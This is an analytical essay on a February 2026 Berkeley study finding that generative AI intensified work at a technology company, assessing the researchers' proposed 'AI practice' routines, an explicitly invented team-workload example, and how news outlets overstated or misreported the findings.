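# Advice to managers from the February 2026 Berkeley study of AI and work intensification

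## What the researchers observed at one technology company

In February 2026, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business reported in Harvard Business Review, a magazine for managers, that people who used generative AI at a US technology company ended up doing more work. Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images from prompts, which are instructions typed in ordinary language. Companies mostly buy it in the hope of saving their staff time.

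Ranganathan and Ye call this work intensification, which means more work, or more demanding work, packed into the working day through a faster pace, a wider scope, fewer breaks or longer hours. A person's day can become more intense even if they go home at the usual time. The researchers advise employers to adopt an "AI practice", meaning norms and routines for how staff use AI and when they stop. They based this advice on a single piece of fieldwork.

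### The fieldwork

From April to December 2025, the researchers conducted an ethnography, a prolonged observation of people in their own setting, at an unnamed company of about 200 people. They observed work on site two days a week, tracked the company's internal communication channels, and held more than 40 interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The 200 is the company's headcount, not the sample size, a distinction some press accounts blurred.

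The methods make up for each other's weaknesses. Interviews are good for learning what people think and remember, but few people would remember a prompt they typed over lunch three weeks ago, or count it as work if they did. An observer in the office can see them type it but learns little about how their day felt, and observing two days a week misses the other three and the evenings.

The company paid for enterprise AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use AI. Many employees took to the tools eagerly, according to Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding*, an article that compares the findings with the experience of heavy AI users elsewhere. The extra work began with the employees themselves, which makes it more surprising than if managers had set quotas for AI use. According to the researchers, pressure from other people came later.

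The workers used the AI tools of 2025. AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) have since become far more capable. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model measured in January 2026 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person five hours, and that its successor could complete about half of those that take twelve, though the second estimate is very uncertain. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly improving at abilities relevant to AI research and development.

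### Three ways the work grew

Ranganathan and Ye observed three forms of work intensification. The first is task expansion, in which workers took on tasks that used to belong to others or that they would previously have outsourced, deferred or avoided. AI made these tasks easy to start and supplied enough of the missing skill for workers to make progress. A lot of this work was programming by people who were not programmers.

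Some of the extra work fell to engineers, who had to review colleagues' AI-assisted code and finish what those colleagues had left incomplete. Transformer describes them as stuck cleaning up after "vibe-coded" work, meaning software built by describing it to an AI without paying much attention to the code it produces. So one person's wider job added to another person's workload, whether or not the second person had chosen to take on more. This seems to me the most useful observation for a manager, since it is the easiest to miss. A designer who ships a small feature looks more productive, but the hour an engineer spent repairing it may not be recorded anywhere.

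The researchers call this kind of growth workload creep. Workers gradually take on more without anyone deciding that they should, and managers may not notice.

The second form is blurred boundaries between work and rest. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that some workers began to prompt AI during the natural breaks in their day, and that tasks eventually filled most of their hours at the office. Workers also described sending a "quick last prompt" before they stepped away, so that the software could continue without them. Each prompt takes seconds, but the worker then spends the break half-waiting for an answer and returns to find the next step ready.

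The same habit appears outside the company. Transformer quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, on setting research agents to work before going on a hike or playing with his toddler, and on a sense of potential work that "gnaws at me". Clark is very different from a typical employee, so his account is weak evidence of how common the feeling is, but it does suggest that the feeling does not depend on having a demanding boss.

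The third form is more multitasking. Workers kept several threads going at once. They wrote code by hand while AI generated another version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived long-postponed tasks because the AI could handle them in the background. Many spoke of having a "partner" in the work. But their days actually involved a "continual switching of attention", frequent checks on the AI's output and a growing number of open tasks, according to a passage of the article quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post of the same title, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

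Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the web framework Django, recognised the pattern. With two or three projects running in parallel, Willison gets a great deal done but has almost no mental energy left for the day after an hour or two. This is the report of one experienced programmer who chooses both the projects and the hours, but it shows that such exhaustion can occur without a manager raising targets.

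The three forms reinforce one another. For example, a product manager who takes on a coding task has one more ongoing task to keep track of, and because it is always open, it is easy to do a little more of it at lunch.

### How the cycle runs

According to the researchers, the extra work persisted after the novelty wore off because of a self-reinforcing cycle with four steps.

1. AI speeds up certain tasks.
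2. The faster pace becomes visible to others, and expectations of speed rise.
3. Workers rely more heavily on AI in order to meet those expectations.
4. Greater reliance widens the scope of what they attempt, which adds to the amount of work, and the cycle starts again from a higher level.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst uses AI to cut a weekly report from a day to two hours, which at first frees six hours. After a month, colleagues expect the report by Monday noon and have begun to ask for a second one, since the first is evidently so quick to produce. The analyst can only keep up by using AI for both. Because the AI tool is now open all day, the analyst also starts building the dashboard that the team used to request from engineering. The added work takes up the six hours, though nobody ordered it.

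The second step matters most, because without it faster work would leave workers with spare time. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the pressure as implicit. Workers could see everyone around them doing more with AI, and this weighed on them. One worker had assumed that higher productivity would mean less work, but said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

Transformer cites a 2013 paper on a similar effect, the "autonomy paradox", among workers with smartphones. Being able to answer messages from anywhere gave each person more freedom over when and where to work, but once everyone could do so, it became an obligation. This earlier case makes the Berkeley account more plausible, but it doesn't show that the effect was equally strong at this company.

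People kept going despite the tiring result partly because the individual moments of prompting felt good, even though the experience as a whole felt draining, a contrast Ye has remarked on. This makes it harder to find out how staff are doing, because their answers will depend on whether they are asked about the last ten minutes or the last month. The entrepreneur Nat Eliason, whom Transformer also quotes, reported never having worked so hard "nor had this much fun with work".

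### What this kind of study can establish

Ethnography is a good way to find out how a process unfolds. Survey designers can only ask about things they have already thought of, and few would probably think to ask about engineers finishing other people's half-built code. A researcher who spends months in an office can follow a change from one person to the next and hear what each of them thought of it. One well-observed company is enough to show that work *can* intensify in this way, with willing workers and no mandate.

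The study is much weaker evidence of how large the effect was and how much of it AI caused. It had no comparison group of similar workers without the tools. If the company had also lost staff that year, or had a big product launch in the autumn, workloads would have risen anyway, and people would probably have used AI to cope. There is no sign that this happened, but ruling it out would take a comparison group. Workers did say that they were doing more at once and felt more pressure than before they used AI, but that comparison depends on their memory of what work used to be like.

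A reader commented on the Transformer article that any study done now will mostly capture ambitious early adopters who are excited about the technology and enjoy using it. The objection has some force here because, where use is voluntary, the heaviest users are the people who most wanted to use AI, and they may also be people who would fill any spare hour with work. Interviewing people across five functions helps a bit because it includes more than engineers, but it doesn't remove the problem.

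A technology company is also an unusual place to study AI's effects on work. In *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, an essay on AI and software engineers, Srinivasa Desikan (2026) calls software engineering arguably the first skilled profession in which generative AI has become everyday infrastructure. The essay cites a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains in which nine in ten developers were using AI coding agents at least weekly by mid-2026. If that view is right, the company may be an early case of what other offices will see later. But Srinivasa Desikan also argues that the effects depend on a person's place in the hierarchy. The essay contrasts Willison, who runs four agents at once and is worn out by about eleven in the morning, with a junior engineer who felt like "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing a manager's instructions along to the AI. Both might count as intensified work,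 or only the first. The effects could be different again in a hospital or an insurance office, and evidence from one technology company can't show whether they are.

Ranganathan and Ye observed wider tasks, interrupted breaks and parallel work, and workers told them they felt busy and under pressure. They inferred that such work, if it continues, may lead to burnout, cognitive fatigue and lower-quality output. This is a warning rather than a result, because they reported no measure of hours, burnout, errors or turnover. The published findings therefore don't show whether people at this company made more mistakes in December than in April, or left in greater numbers. The inference is reasonable, and some of it relies on earlier research, such as the studies Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions, which found that task-switching lowers productivity.

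Ranganathan and Ye described the research as still in progress when the article came out. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published a working paper or any fuller account of the fieldwork. A longer paper could, for example, report how many interviewees described each form of intensification and whether any heavy AI users ended up with a lighter week.

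## What Ranganathan and Ye told organizations to do

Ranganathan and Ye address their advice mainly to companies. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership), they write that asking employees to regulate themselves "isn't a winning strategy". They don't argue the point at length, but their observations give several reasons for it.

### Why they look to the company

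Workers barely noticed the extra work at the time. Typing a line to an AI system felt closer to chatting than to starting a task, and some realised only in hindsight that their breaks no longer refreshed them. These workers were late to feel that they had done enough, which makes that feeling a poor signal for when to stop.

The work can also be fun, which makes it harder to stop. Willison knows people who are losing sleep because they can't resist building another feature with "just one more prompt". He thinks AI has upset decades of intuition about what pace of work people can sustain, and that finding a new balance will take time and some discipline.

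The strongest reason for a company-wide response is probably that workers took their idea of a normal pace from one another. Suppose one analyst in a team of six stops sending prompts after five o'clock. The other five still have results waiting in the morning, so the analyst looks slow. Having all six stop at five would solve this, but the analyst can't bring that about alone. Ranganathan and Ye still give individuals some part in the response, saying that "both individuals and companies" should change their habits.

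Managers may not see that anything is wrong. The extra effort is voluntary, people often describe it as enjoyable experimentation, and output goes up. Engineers often helped their colleagues informally, in Slack threads or quick chats at someone's desk. Workers also absorbed tasks that might once have justified hiring someone, so a team may never ask for another person, which is often how a manager learns that the team is overloaded.

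The problem gets harder to see with time. In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley Haas, Ye said that expectations can gradually reset until "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". By then a manager has no baseline for the workload. Ranganathan and Ye therefore worry that organizations will struggle to tell real productivity gains from a pace that people can't keep up. Output would look much the same in the first few months of either.

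### The AI practice

Ranganathan and Ye define an AI practice as a set of "intentional norms and routines" that settle three things:

- how people use AI
- when it is appropriate to stop
- how work should and should not expand in response to what AI makes possible

They don't give a separate example for each part, but it's easy to think of some. A norm on use might require people to read AI-written code themselves before asking a colleague to review it. A norm on stopping might rule out prompting during lunch. A norm on expansion might let designers build prototypes with AI but require an engineer's agreement before they change the live product.

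Ye described an AI practice to Counts as being intentional about the "rhythm and boundaries" of work with AI, rather than speeding up just because the technology makes it possible. Many companies already have rules about which AI tools staff may use and what data they may enter, but these rules protect the company's information and have little effect on workload.

The two researchers then name three routines that organizations "should consider adopting": intentional pauses, sequencing and human grounding. They describe the benefits tentatively, writing that workers "could benefit" from pauses and that organizations "can benefit" from the other two. They are much more confident that organizations will lose nothing by adopting the routines.

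### Intentional pauses

An intentional pause is a short, structured moment for people to check their direction, reconsider their assumptions or absorb information before they continue. Ranganathan and Ye suggest it as a response to faster work and blurred boundaries between work and rest.

Office work used to contain many accidental pauses, such as waiting for a colleague's reply or facing a blank page, and people could think during them. AI removes some of these pauses and makes it easy to fill the rest, so the company has to put some back deliberately.

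The only pause Ranganathan and Ye describe in detail is the decision pause. Before a team finalizes a major decision, someone has to offer one counterargument and one explicit link to the organization's goals. For example, a team might be about to release a sign-up page that a designer built with AI in two days. The counterargument might be that the page asks for a phone number, which will put some customers off. The link might be that the company wants more trial users this quarter. If nobody can name a link, the team may have built the page only because it was easy.

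A counterargument helps catch a bad version of a good idea, and the link to goals helps catch work that has no purpose. The link matters more with AI. People seldom spent three weeks on something without asking what it was for, but they may well not ask if AI lets them finish it in an afternoon.

Ranganathan and Ye claim that such pauses "would not slow work overall" but would stop overload from building up unnoticed. They also expect better decisions and healthier boundaries. Their example supports the claim about decisions more directly than the claim about boundaries. A counterargument may well improve a product launch, but it's unclear how it would stop anyone from prompting AI over lunch.

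### Sequencing

Ranganathan and Ye recommend sequencing, which means setting norms for when work moves forward as well as how fast. Teams would batch non-urgent notifications, hold updates until a natural breakpoint, and protect focus windows from interruptions. These norms address the multitasking the researchers observed.

They expect it to work by reducing context switches. Each time a worker turns from a document to an agent's question and back, they have to recall where they were. If four questions wait until eleven-thirty, the worker answers them together and has to recall their place only once. The researchers say work then advances in "coherent phases" while teams "maintain overall throughput", meaning they finish as much as before.

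Sequencing could also weaken the cycle that drove the extra work, although the researchers don't spell this out. If everyone on a team knows that nobody reads updates before eleven-thirty, a reply at eleven-thirty counts as prompt. A worker who mutes notifications without a team norm avoids the same interruptions but may get a reputation for being hard to reach.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of people waiting for an AI agent to finish a task, suggests one difficulty with sequencing. Because the agent might finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, participants who turned to something else were monitoring two things at once. Muting the notification may not fully solve this, since the worker still knows the agent could be stuck. The study tested a prototype, Sidecar, that took nearly the opposite approach from sequencing. It made waiting with the agent more worthwhile,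 and it appears to have reduced the time people spent away from the agent's tab.

Running several agents at once makes this harder. Four participants in that study described doing so, and one of them spoke of "skipping between conversations". *ParallelPilot* (2026) draws on a study of 14 developers who regularly run several AI coding sessions at once. They already found it a burden to coordinate and monitor the sessions, and after an interruption they had to reconstruct what each one had been doing. So the problem that sequencing addresses exists outside the company in the Berkeley study, at least among software developers.

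### Human grounding

Human grounding is protected time for talking and listening to colleagues. It can be a brief check-in, a moment of shared reflection or a structured dialogue. Ranganathan and Ye recommend it because AI enables more "solo, self-contained work". A product manager who once needed an engineer to explain part of the code can now ask the AI instead.

Ranganathan and Ye say conversation helps in two ways. It interrupts long stretches of solo work with AI, which helps workers regain perspective. It also supports creativity, because AI supplies "a single, synthesized perspective" and creative insight depends on hearing several human ones. For example, three designers who put the same question to the same model may get similar answers, but they are more likely to discover that they disagree if they ask each other.

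The researchers don't say how much time human grounding takes. Ye told Counts that the intention behind the whole AI practice "is not to slow innovation", and that companies should aim for gains that last.

### An illustrative week for a team of eight

The following example and its numbers are invented. It shows how the three routines would change a working week and under what conditions an organization would lose nothing by adopting them.

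A product team has five engineers, two designers and a product manager. They work seven hours a day, from nine to five with an hour for lunch. Each person keeps three AI agents running in the background, and each agent finishes, stalls or asks a question about once an hour. The designers and the product manager also write code with AI, and the engineers review it.

| Time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
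| 9:00–9:30 | Start the agents | Read messages, start the agents |
| 9:30–11:30 | Own work, answering agents as they report | Focus window |
| 11:30–12:00 | The same | Read and answer messages |
| Lunch | Some prompting | Some prompting |
| 1:00–2:30 | Own work, answering agents as they report | Focus window Monday to Thursday; decision pauses and shared reflection on Friday |
| 2:30–3:00 | The same | Read and answer messages |
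| 3:00–4:30 | Meetings and code review, with prompting throughout | Meetings and code review, with a short check-in on three days |
| 4:30–5:00 | Loose ends and a last prompt | Read and answer messages, and a last prompt |

Before the change, three agents that each need attention once an hour interrupt a person every 20 minutes, or 21 times a day. That makes 105 interruptions a week for each person and 840 for the team. After the change, everyone reads messages at four set times a day. If one urgent message a day still gets through to each person, each is interrupted five times a day. That makes 25 interruptions a week for each person and 200 for the team.

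Each person has 16 hours of protected time a week, made up of five two-hour focus windows in the morning and four 90-minute ones in the afternoon.

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions, whole team | 840 | 200 |
| Protected hours, each person | 0 | 16 |
| Protected hours, whole team | 0 | 128 |
| Hours in pauses and check-ins, whole team | 0 | 12 |
| Engineers' hours on colleagues' AI-assisted code | 9 | 9 |

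The 12 hours come from two 15-minute decision pauses, three 10-minute check-ins and one half-hour of shared reflection, all with eight people present. Whether the team gets those hours back depends on how long people take to refocus after an interruption. At two minutes each, avoiding 640 interruptions saves a little over 21 hours, so the team comes out about nine hours ahead. At one minute each, it saves less than 11 hours, so the team loses time. The team breaks even at about 68 seconds per interruption.

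Another drawback is that agents sit idle. During the two-hour morning window, each agent works for an hour and then waits an hour for someone to look at its work. With 24 agents, that is 120 idle hours a week in the mornings alone. This hardly matters if the team is short of human attention, because nobody would have had time to use the extra output properly. But if the team's progress depends on how fast the agents work, it will finish less.

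So the claims that work won't slow down and that throughput will hold could both be true. Whether they are depends on quantities that differ from team to team, and Ranganathan and Ye report no measurements of them. They observed the company without the routines, so they couldn't see how the routines affected its output. More capable agents would also affect whether the claims hold. An agent that needs help only every three hours interrupts people less often, but they could lose that benefit if they respond by running nine agents.

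### Where the remedies don't fit the problem

Two rows in the tables don't change. People still send some prompts over lunch, and engineers still spend nine hours a week on their colleagues' code. Both behaviors were among the researchers' main observations.

The total is nine hours if the two designers and the product manager each submit four pieces of AI-assisted code a week and an engineer needs 45 minutes to review and repair each one. Sequencing can move that work to a better time of day but can't reduce it. None of the three routines limits how much new work people take on or gives engineers any relief from reviewing it.

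Ranganathan and Ye's definition of an AI practice includes norms on how work should and should not expand, but they don't offer any. This is a serious gap because task expansion is the form of intensification that most directly adds to the total amount of work, and it contributes to the other two forms.

Having to link each new coding task to the organization's goals would stop a designer from starting some of them, but the decision pause applies only to *major decisions*, and workload creep happens without a decision. Workers at the company described "just trying things" with AI. Each experiment was too small to call for a counterargument, but together they widened the workers' jobs. To catch this growth, a team would need a different routine, in which it regularly reviews everything people have taken on since the last review.

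The advice on rest is also thin. The definition covers when to stop, and the researchers say that pauses support healthier boundaries, but they suggest no rules about prompting in the evening, during lunch or just before leaving work. An intentional pause is a break during work for thinking about work, so it doesn't give people who have lost their lunch break the time they need away from thinking about it.

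Human grounding has the reverse problem. It's a remedy for isolation, which isn't among the three forms of intensification the researchers reported. Isolation does have some basis in what they saw, since AI tools made workers less dependent on one another. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes Rebecca Silverstein, a clinical social worker who was not part of the study. Silverstein thinks workers who give up breaks and fill every part of the day with tasks lose relationships that matter as much as the work itself, which would make isolation a consequence of blurred boundaries.

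Many workers value contact with their colleagues. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 64 percent of US workers were extremely or very satisfied with their relationships with co-workers, far more than for any other aspect of the job. But the survey doesn't show that AI is weakening those relationships. At the company in the Berkeley study, engineers may even have had more contact than before, because colleagues kept coming to them for coaching, which added to their workload. An engineer might find a check-in to be one more interruption, even if a researcher who has spent all day alone with a chatbot might welcome it.

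The best reply to these objections is that Ranganathan and Ye asked organizations to *consider* the three routines, in a magazine article about research in progress. They never presented the routines as a complete programme. The broad definition leaves a company free to add limits on scope that suit its own work. In the example above, the team could agree to limit each designer and the product manager to two pieces of code a week, which would cut the engineers' review time from nine hours to four and a half. Or the team could count review as scheduled work and drop something else to make room for it.

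The routines might also reduce task expansion indirectly. If nobody expects an instant response, workers have less reason to rely on AI for everything, so they may take on fewer new tasks. But a worker with 16 quiet hours a week might use some of them to start a new project, since AI makes starting so easy.

The reply successfully defends the idea of an AI practice, but it is much less help to a manager who adopts only the three routines. That manager will organize the extra work better but leave most of it in place. Each company has to write for itself the part of the practice that would limit the work, and that part is also the hardest to agree on. For example, a designer who has just learned to ship small features may not want to stop, and the manager may not want to ask them to.

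### Whether employers will hold back

Several journalists who covered the study doubted that companies would follow its advice. Landymore, in *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI*, wrote that the researchers "optimistically suggest" stronger guidelines. Tech Brew, a business and technology outlet, told readers not to expect companies to slow down a "productivity gold rush" voluntarily. It compared AI to the power loom, which raised weavers' output many times over and left them working harder to meet higher quotas. Gizmodo wrote that "the ratchet of productivity only turns one way" and that a start-up's chief executive might love the Berkeley findings.

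These are opinions, but an economic argument supports them. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model of an employer who can't observe effort directly. The employer pays each worker α + βX, where α is a fixed sum, X is the worker's output and β is the share of output the worker receives. In this model, AI can raise effort in two ways. It makes an hour of work more productive, so an extra hour pays better. It can also improve monitoring, so that measured output reflects effort more closely and the employer can tie more of the pay to output.

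A third factor can shorten working hours. People who become better off usually want more free time, so workers who receive much of the gains from AI should choose to work less. If most of the gains go to the employer, or to customers through lower prices, this effect is weak and the longer hours remain.

The data fit this account reasonably well. Jiang and colleagues used time diaries that Americans filled in between 2004 and 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, working time rose more in occupations with greater exposure to generative AI. The increase was 3.75 hours a week larger in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. For AI exposure more generally, they found larger increases in hours where a few employers dominated local hiring and where companies faced strong competition for customers. The main analysis leaves out the technology sector, and the data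 end before AI agents became common, so these results are at best indirect evidence about a company like the one in the Berkeley study.

If the model is right, it undermines what Ranganathan and Ye seem to assume in their advice, that leaders overlook the extra load and would act if they noticed it. In the model, everyone is aware of the load, and the employer's incentives lead to longer hours. A company that gave up some output to protect its staff could lose customers to a rival that didn't.

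Ranganathan and Ye answer that overload will eventually hurt the company through errors, weaker decisions and staff who leave. An employer who believes this has a selfish reason to limit workloads. But the researchers inferred these harms rather than measuring them, and they say leaders can easily miss them until it's too late. A finance director could fairly ask for evidence that the harms outweigh the output the company would give up.

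Staff at some companies have faced much stronger pressure to use AI than those at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied. Fortune (2026) reports that one Amazon employee described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Amazon had told staff that their usage would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens they used (tokens are the small units of text that AI models process). A rule against prompting at lunch would probably not last at a company with such a leaderboard.

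Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) found some evidence on the other side in *When Less Is More*, a study of a large medical-device company. The company had required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Query counts clustered at the target, and 31 percent of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The company then revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100. By comparing branches that made the change at different times, Gong and colleagues estimated that it reduced queries by 30 percent and raised monthly sales among sales employees by 7 percent. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the reduction.

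In this case, a company chose to ease the pressure and did better for it, so rising pressure can be reversed. The case isn't a close match for the Berkeley advice, though, because the company mostly eliminated queries that people sent only to meet a quota, which were easy to give up. The extra work at the company in the Berkeley study was real, some of it was useful, and no quota required it.

Companies may limit AI use more to save money than out of concern for staff. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reports that employers are changing their incentives as they start to feel the costs of AI. A company that pays for every prompt has a reason to discourage pointless ones, but not to stop a designer from doing an engineer's job if the designer using AI is cheaper.

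A few executives have begun to ask openly who should benefit from the time AI saves. *Companies are cashing in on AI productivity gains* (Burleigh, 2026) reports on a panel at a Fortune conference. Maggie Hulce of the job site Indeed said that AI saves its employees six hours a week. The company wants to put that time toward creative thinking and innovation, which may well be more enjoyable but is still work. Amanda Poole, the chief people officer of the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, is considering a "well-being quotient" for splitting the gain between the company and its staff.

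Poole used the example of a 20 percent productivity gain. With that gain, a person could do 40 hours of work in 33 hours and 20 minutes. An even split would give the worker about three hours and 20 minutes of free time a week and the company the same amount of extra work. "We haven't solved it," Poole said. The three routines don't settle how to split the time either, since a company could adopt all of them and still keep all six hours and 40 minutes.

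## How business outlets turned the advice into guidance

Most managers who know about the AI practice probably heard of it second-hand. Harvard Business Review published the article on February 9, 2026, and by the next day Axios, Fortune, Entrepreneur and Tech Brew had all run their own accounts. These accounts relied on a short magazine article with no research paper behind it, so reading several of them provides little more evidence than reading one.

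Some outlets stayed close to the original. The careers site Isarta described the fieldwork accurately in *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* and wrote that intensification "can lead to" worse quality and burnout. Chef, a Swedish magazine for managers, ran an article whose headline translates as "AI increases the workload – here's how to handle it". The teaser for it in Chef's *Deloitte* (2026) credits only "new research".

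### From routines to rules

The advice first became firmer in Harvard Business Review's own summary of the article. Ranganathan and Ye had asked organizations to consider three routines. The magazine wrote that companies "need to adopt" an AI practice, which it described as "norms and standards" where the researchers had written "norms and routines". It did name all three routines and said that a practice "can include" them. But "standards" suggests requirements that people can fail to meet, rather than things a team does at a certain time of day, so someone who read only the summary could reasonably expect to have to write a policy.

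German-language outlets went further in this direction. *Study*, an article on the German technology news site Heise, reports that the researchers recommend that companies set clear rules for using AI and decide deliberately how far people's work should expand. In Switzerland, Netzwoche's *KI entlastet nicht* (2026) reports that the researchers call for "klare Nutzungsregeln" (clear usage rules), using the verb *fordern*, which is closer to "demand" than to "suggest".

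Clear rules are easier to announce than a new rhythm of work, but managers can also more easily confuse them with policies they already have. A manager who reads that researchers want usage rules may conclude that the company's existing policy on approved tools and confidential data is enough.

Heise's emphasis on scope is more useful to managers than the three routines alone, because a deliberate decision about scope would limit task expansion, which the routines don't address.

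*AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026), from the American news site Axios, says companies "may need AI guardrails" to prevent overwork and protect the increase in productivity. People who work with AI mostly use "guardrails" for limits on what the software will produce, so a manager might well pass the problem to the IT department. But if the word is taken to mean limits on people's hours, guardrails such as a cut-off time would fill the gap in the advice on rest.

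Axios also implies that a company can have both benefits at once. The researchers similarly say that pauses wouldn't slow work overall. Neither tells managers what to do if those benefits conflict, for instance if a six o'clock cut-off delays a release by a week.

*Why AI is Increasing Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026), from the German marketing platform OMR, changes the meaning of the advice most by presenting sequencing as working on one stream at a time. Ranganathan and Ye proposed milder norms that control when information reaches people, none of which stops anyone from keeping several pieces of work open.

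In the invented team of eight, each person runs three agents. Under the researchers' version of the advice, all 24 agents keep running, although they sometimes wait for an answer. Under OMR's version, each person runs one agent, so the team switches off the other 16 and loses 560 hours of agent time over a 35-hour week.

This could still be a good trade. The team would have much less AI output to review, and people would have fewer open tasks on their minds. Having too many wore out the workers in the Berkeley study. "One thing at a time" is also easy to remember and to check. But unlike batching, it leaves people with nothing to do while the agent works, so they can either watch it or break the rule by starting something else. OMR's version is also stricter than the policy the researchers proposed, and the researchers didn't try either one.

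In Fortune's coverage, a pause came to mean rest. Its March article, which discussed the study alongside work by the software company ActivTrak and Boston Consulting Group, reported that workers were filling their natural breaks with prompts, and added that employees "need time to recharge" or they may become less productive (Fortune, 2026). That is sensible, but the intentional pause the study recommends isn't a rest. A manager who treats the two as the same may give staff a new meeting instead of the lunch hour they needed back.

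| Source | Wording of the advice | What a manager might do |
|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and Ye | Consider pauses, sequencing and human grounding | Change the team's routine |
| Harvard Business Review's summary | Companies "need to adopt" norms and standards | Write a standard that includes the routines |
| Heise | Clear rules and deliberate decisions about scope | Settle who may take on which tasks |
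| Netzwoche | Clear usage rules | Write or reissue a usage policy |
| Axios | Guardrails | Set a limit, such as a cut-off time |
| OMR | One stream of work at a time | Stop people running several agents at once |
| Fortune, in March | Time to recharge | Protect lunch and other breaks |

Most of this language describes human grounding poorly. Rules and guardrails restrict what people do, and a manager can't get colleagues to talk to each other that way. Someone who turns the whole AI practice into a list of limits will probably lose human grounding before the other parts.

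Outlets understandably made the advice more concrete, since "protected time to connect" leaves a manager with a lot to work out and readers of business sites want steps they can take right away. But writers and editors added the detail, including the detail that makes OMR's rule sound more precise than sequencing, and no extra evidence supports it.

### What happened to productivity

Outlets disagreed most about productivity, although they had all read the same article. In a one-sentence summary, Harvard Business Review wrote that AI tools "made productivity surge". Heise reported that productivity "increased significantly". Tom's Hardware wrote in *Using AI actually increases burnout despite productivity improvements, study shows* that AI has the potential to "marginally improve" productivity. Small (2026) wrote in Entrepreneur's *New Alarming Study Reveals AI Is Making Us Work More, Not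 Less* that fatigue and burnout offset any productivity gains.

Reports of a surge in productivity, a significant increase, a marginal one and no gain contradict each other, and the study can't show which is right because Ranganathan and Ye didn't measure productivity. They watched people attempt more work and heard them describe it. Attempting more work can lead to more finished work, but also to more half-built code for an engineer to repair. OMR called the intensification "measurable," but the researchers published no measurements of it.

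Small's version is the most likely to mislead a manager. The researchers warned that an early surge in productivity can give way to lower-quality work and turnover. The technology news site ITPro conveyed this accurately, writing that the strain "risks eating away at productivity gains". Small presented this possible later loss as one that had already cancelled out the benefit.

That may even be true for some teams. Suppose AI saves each of the eight people in the invented team two hours a week, for a total of 16. The engineers spend nine hours repairing their colleagues' AI-assisted code, so the team still gains seven. If AI saves each person only one hour, the team is an hour worse off. A manager can find out which case applies by asking engineers to record their repair time for a couple of weeks, and would learn more from that than from any of the four accounts.

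The difference affects what a manager should do. If AI brings no net gain, limiting its use has no downside, and the company might as well cancel some subscriptions. If the gains are real for now, limits reduce output today in return for less strain later, and the manager has to persuade a finance director to accept that trade-off. Someone who relies on Small's article to argue for the AI practice will have a weak case once a colleague produces evidence that output has risen.

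### From a risk of burnout to a finding of burnout

Ranganathan and Ye inferred that intensified work may lead to burnout. Many accounts reported this inference as a finding. Tom's Hardware wrote that the extra pressure was "resulting in more unforced errors and more frequent employee burnout", although the researchers did not count errors or cases of burnout.

The change often happened in the headline. ITPro wrote in its headline that teams are "now facing" higher levels of burnout, but its article describes workers who *risk* it. In August, the Swedish business site Dagens PS published *AI skulle spara tid* (Jacobs, 2026) under a headline about "factories of burnt-out people", but Jacobs wrote in the article that new research shows a growing *risk* of burnout. Headlines have little room for words like "may", and a busy manager may not read further.

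In the same one-sentence summary, Harvard Business Review listed "cognitive fatigue, unsustainable hours, and other problems" among the things the study *found*. A journalist who relied on the publisher's own description would have made the mistake in good faith.

Other outlets accurately presented the harm as uncertain. Axios wrote that AI "could" hurt workers in the long term, and Heise wrote that faster work was "possibly" at the expense of their health. Heise also reported that the study was still in progress.

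The distinction changes what a manager looks for. If the study had found widespread burnout, it would make sense to look first for burnt-out staff. But the workers in the Berkeley study were, roughly speaking, excited about AI and busy with new projects while their workload was growing. A manager who sees the same enthusiasm may wrongly decide that the problem hasn't reached their team. The better early signs are those the researchers observed, such as prompts sent over lunch and engineers who spend their afternoons on other people's code.

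### Percentages with no source in the study

Some posts credit the study with statistics it doesn't contain. The blog post *Berkeley Study Finds AI Increases Employee Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026) lists these as key findings:

- 83 percent of employees reported a higher workload because of AI.
- 62 percent of mid-level staff and 61 percent of entry-level staff reported burnout.
- 38 percent of managers did.

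None of these figures is in the Harvard Business Review article.

The 62 percent figure also appears in TianPan.co's *UC Berkeley Study*, a forum post with a headline about AI "power users" burning out first. There it is the share of people who report unsustainable workloads, not the rate of burnout among mid-level staff. Unless two surveys happened to produce the same figure, at least one of the posts probably misreports it.

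The forum poster praises the study's ethnographic method and writes, "This wasn't a survey monkey questionnaire." That is correct, and it's a good reason to doubt the post's headline. The poster also says the researchers tracked 200 employees. Together, that number and the headline's figure suggest that 124 people told the researchers their workload was unsustainable, but the researchers held only 40-odd interviews.

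The source of the percentages is still unclear. They look like results from a workforce survey that broke down answers by job level. The survey may have come from the recruitment firm DHR, which the news site Decrypt credits as a source in its coverage, but nothing yet connects DHR to these figures.

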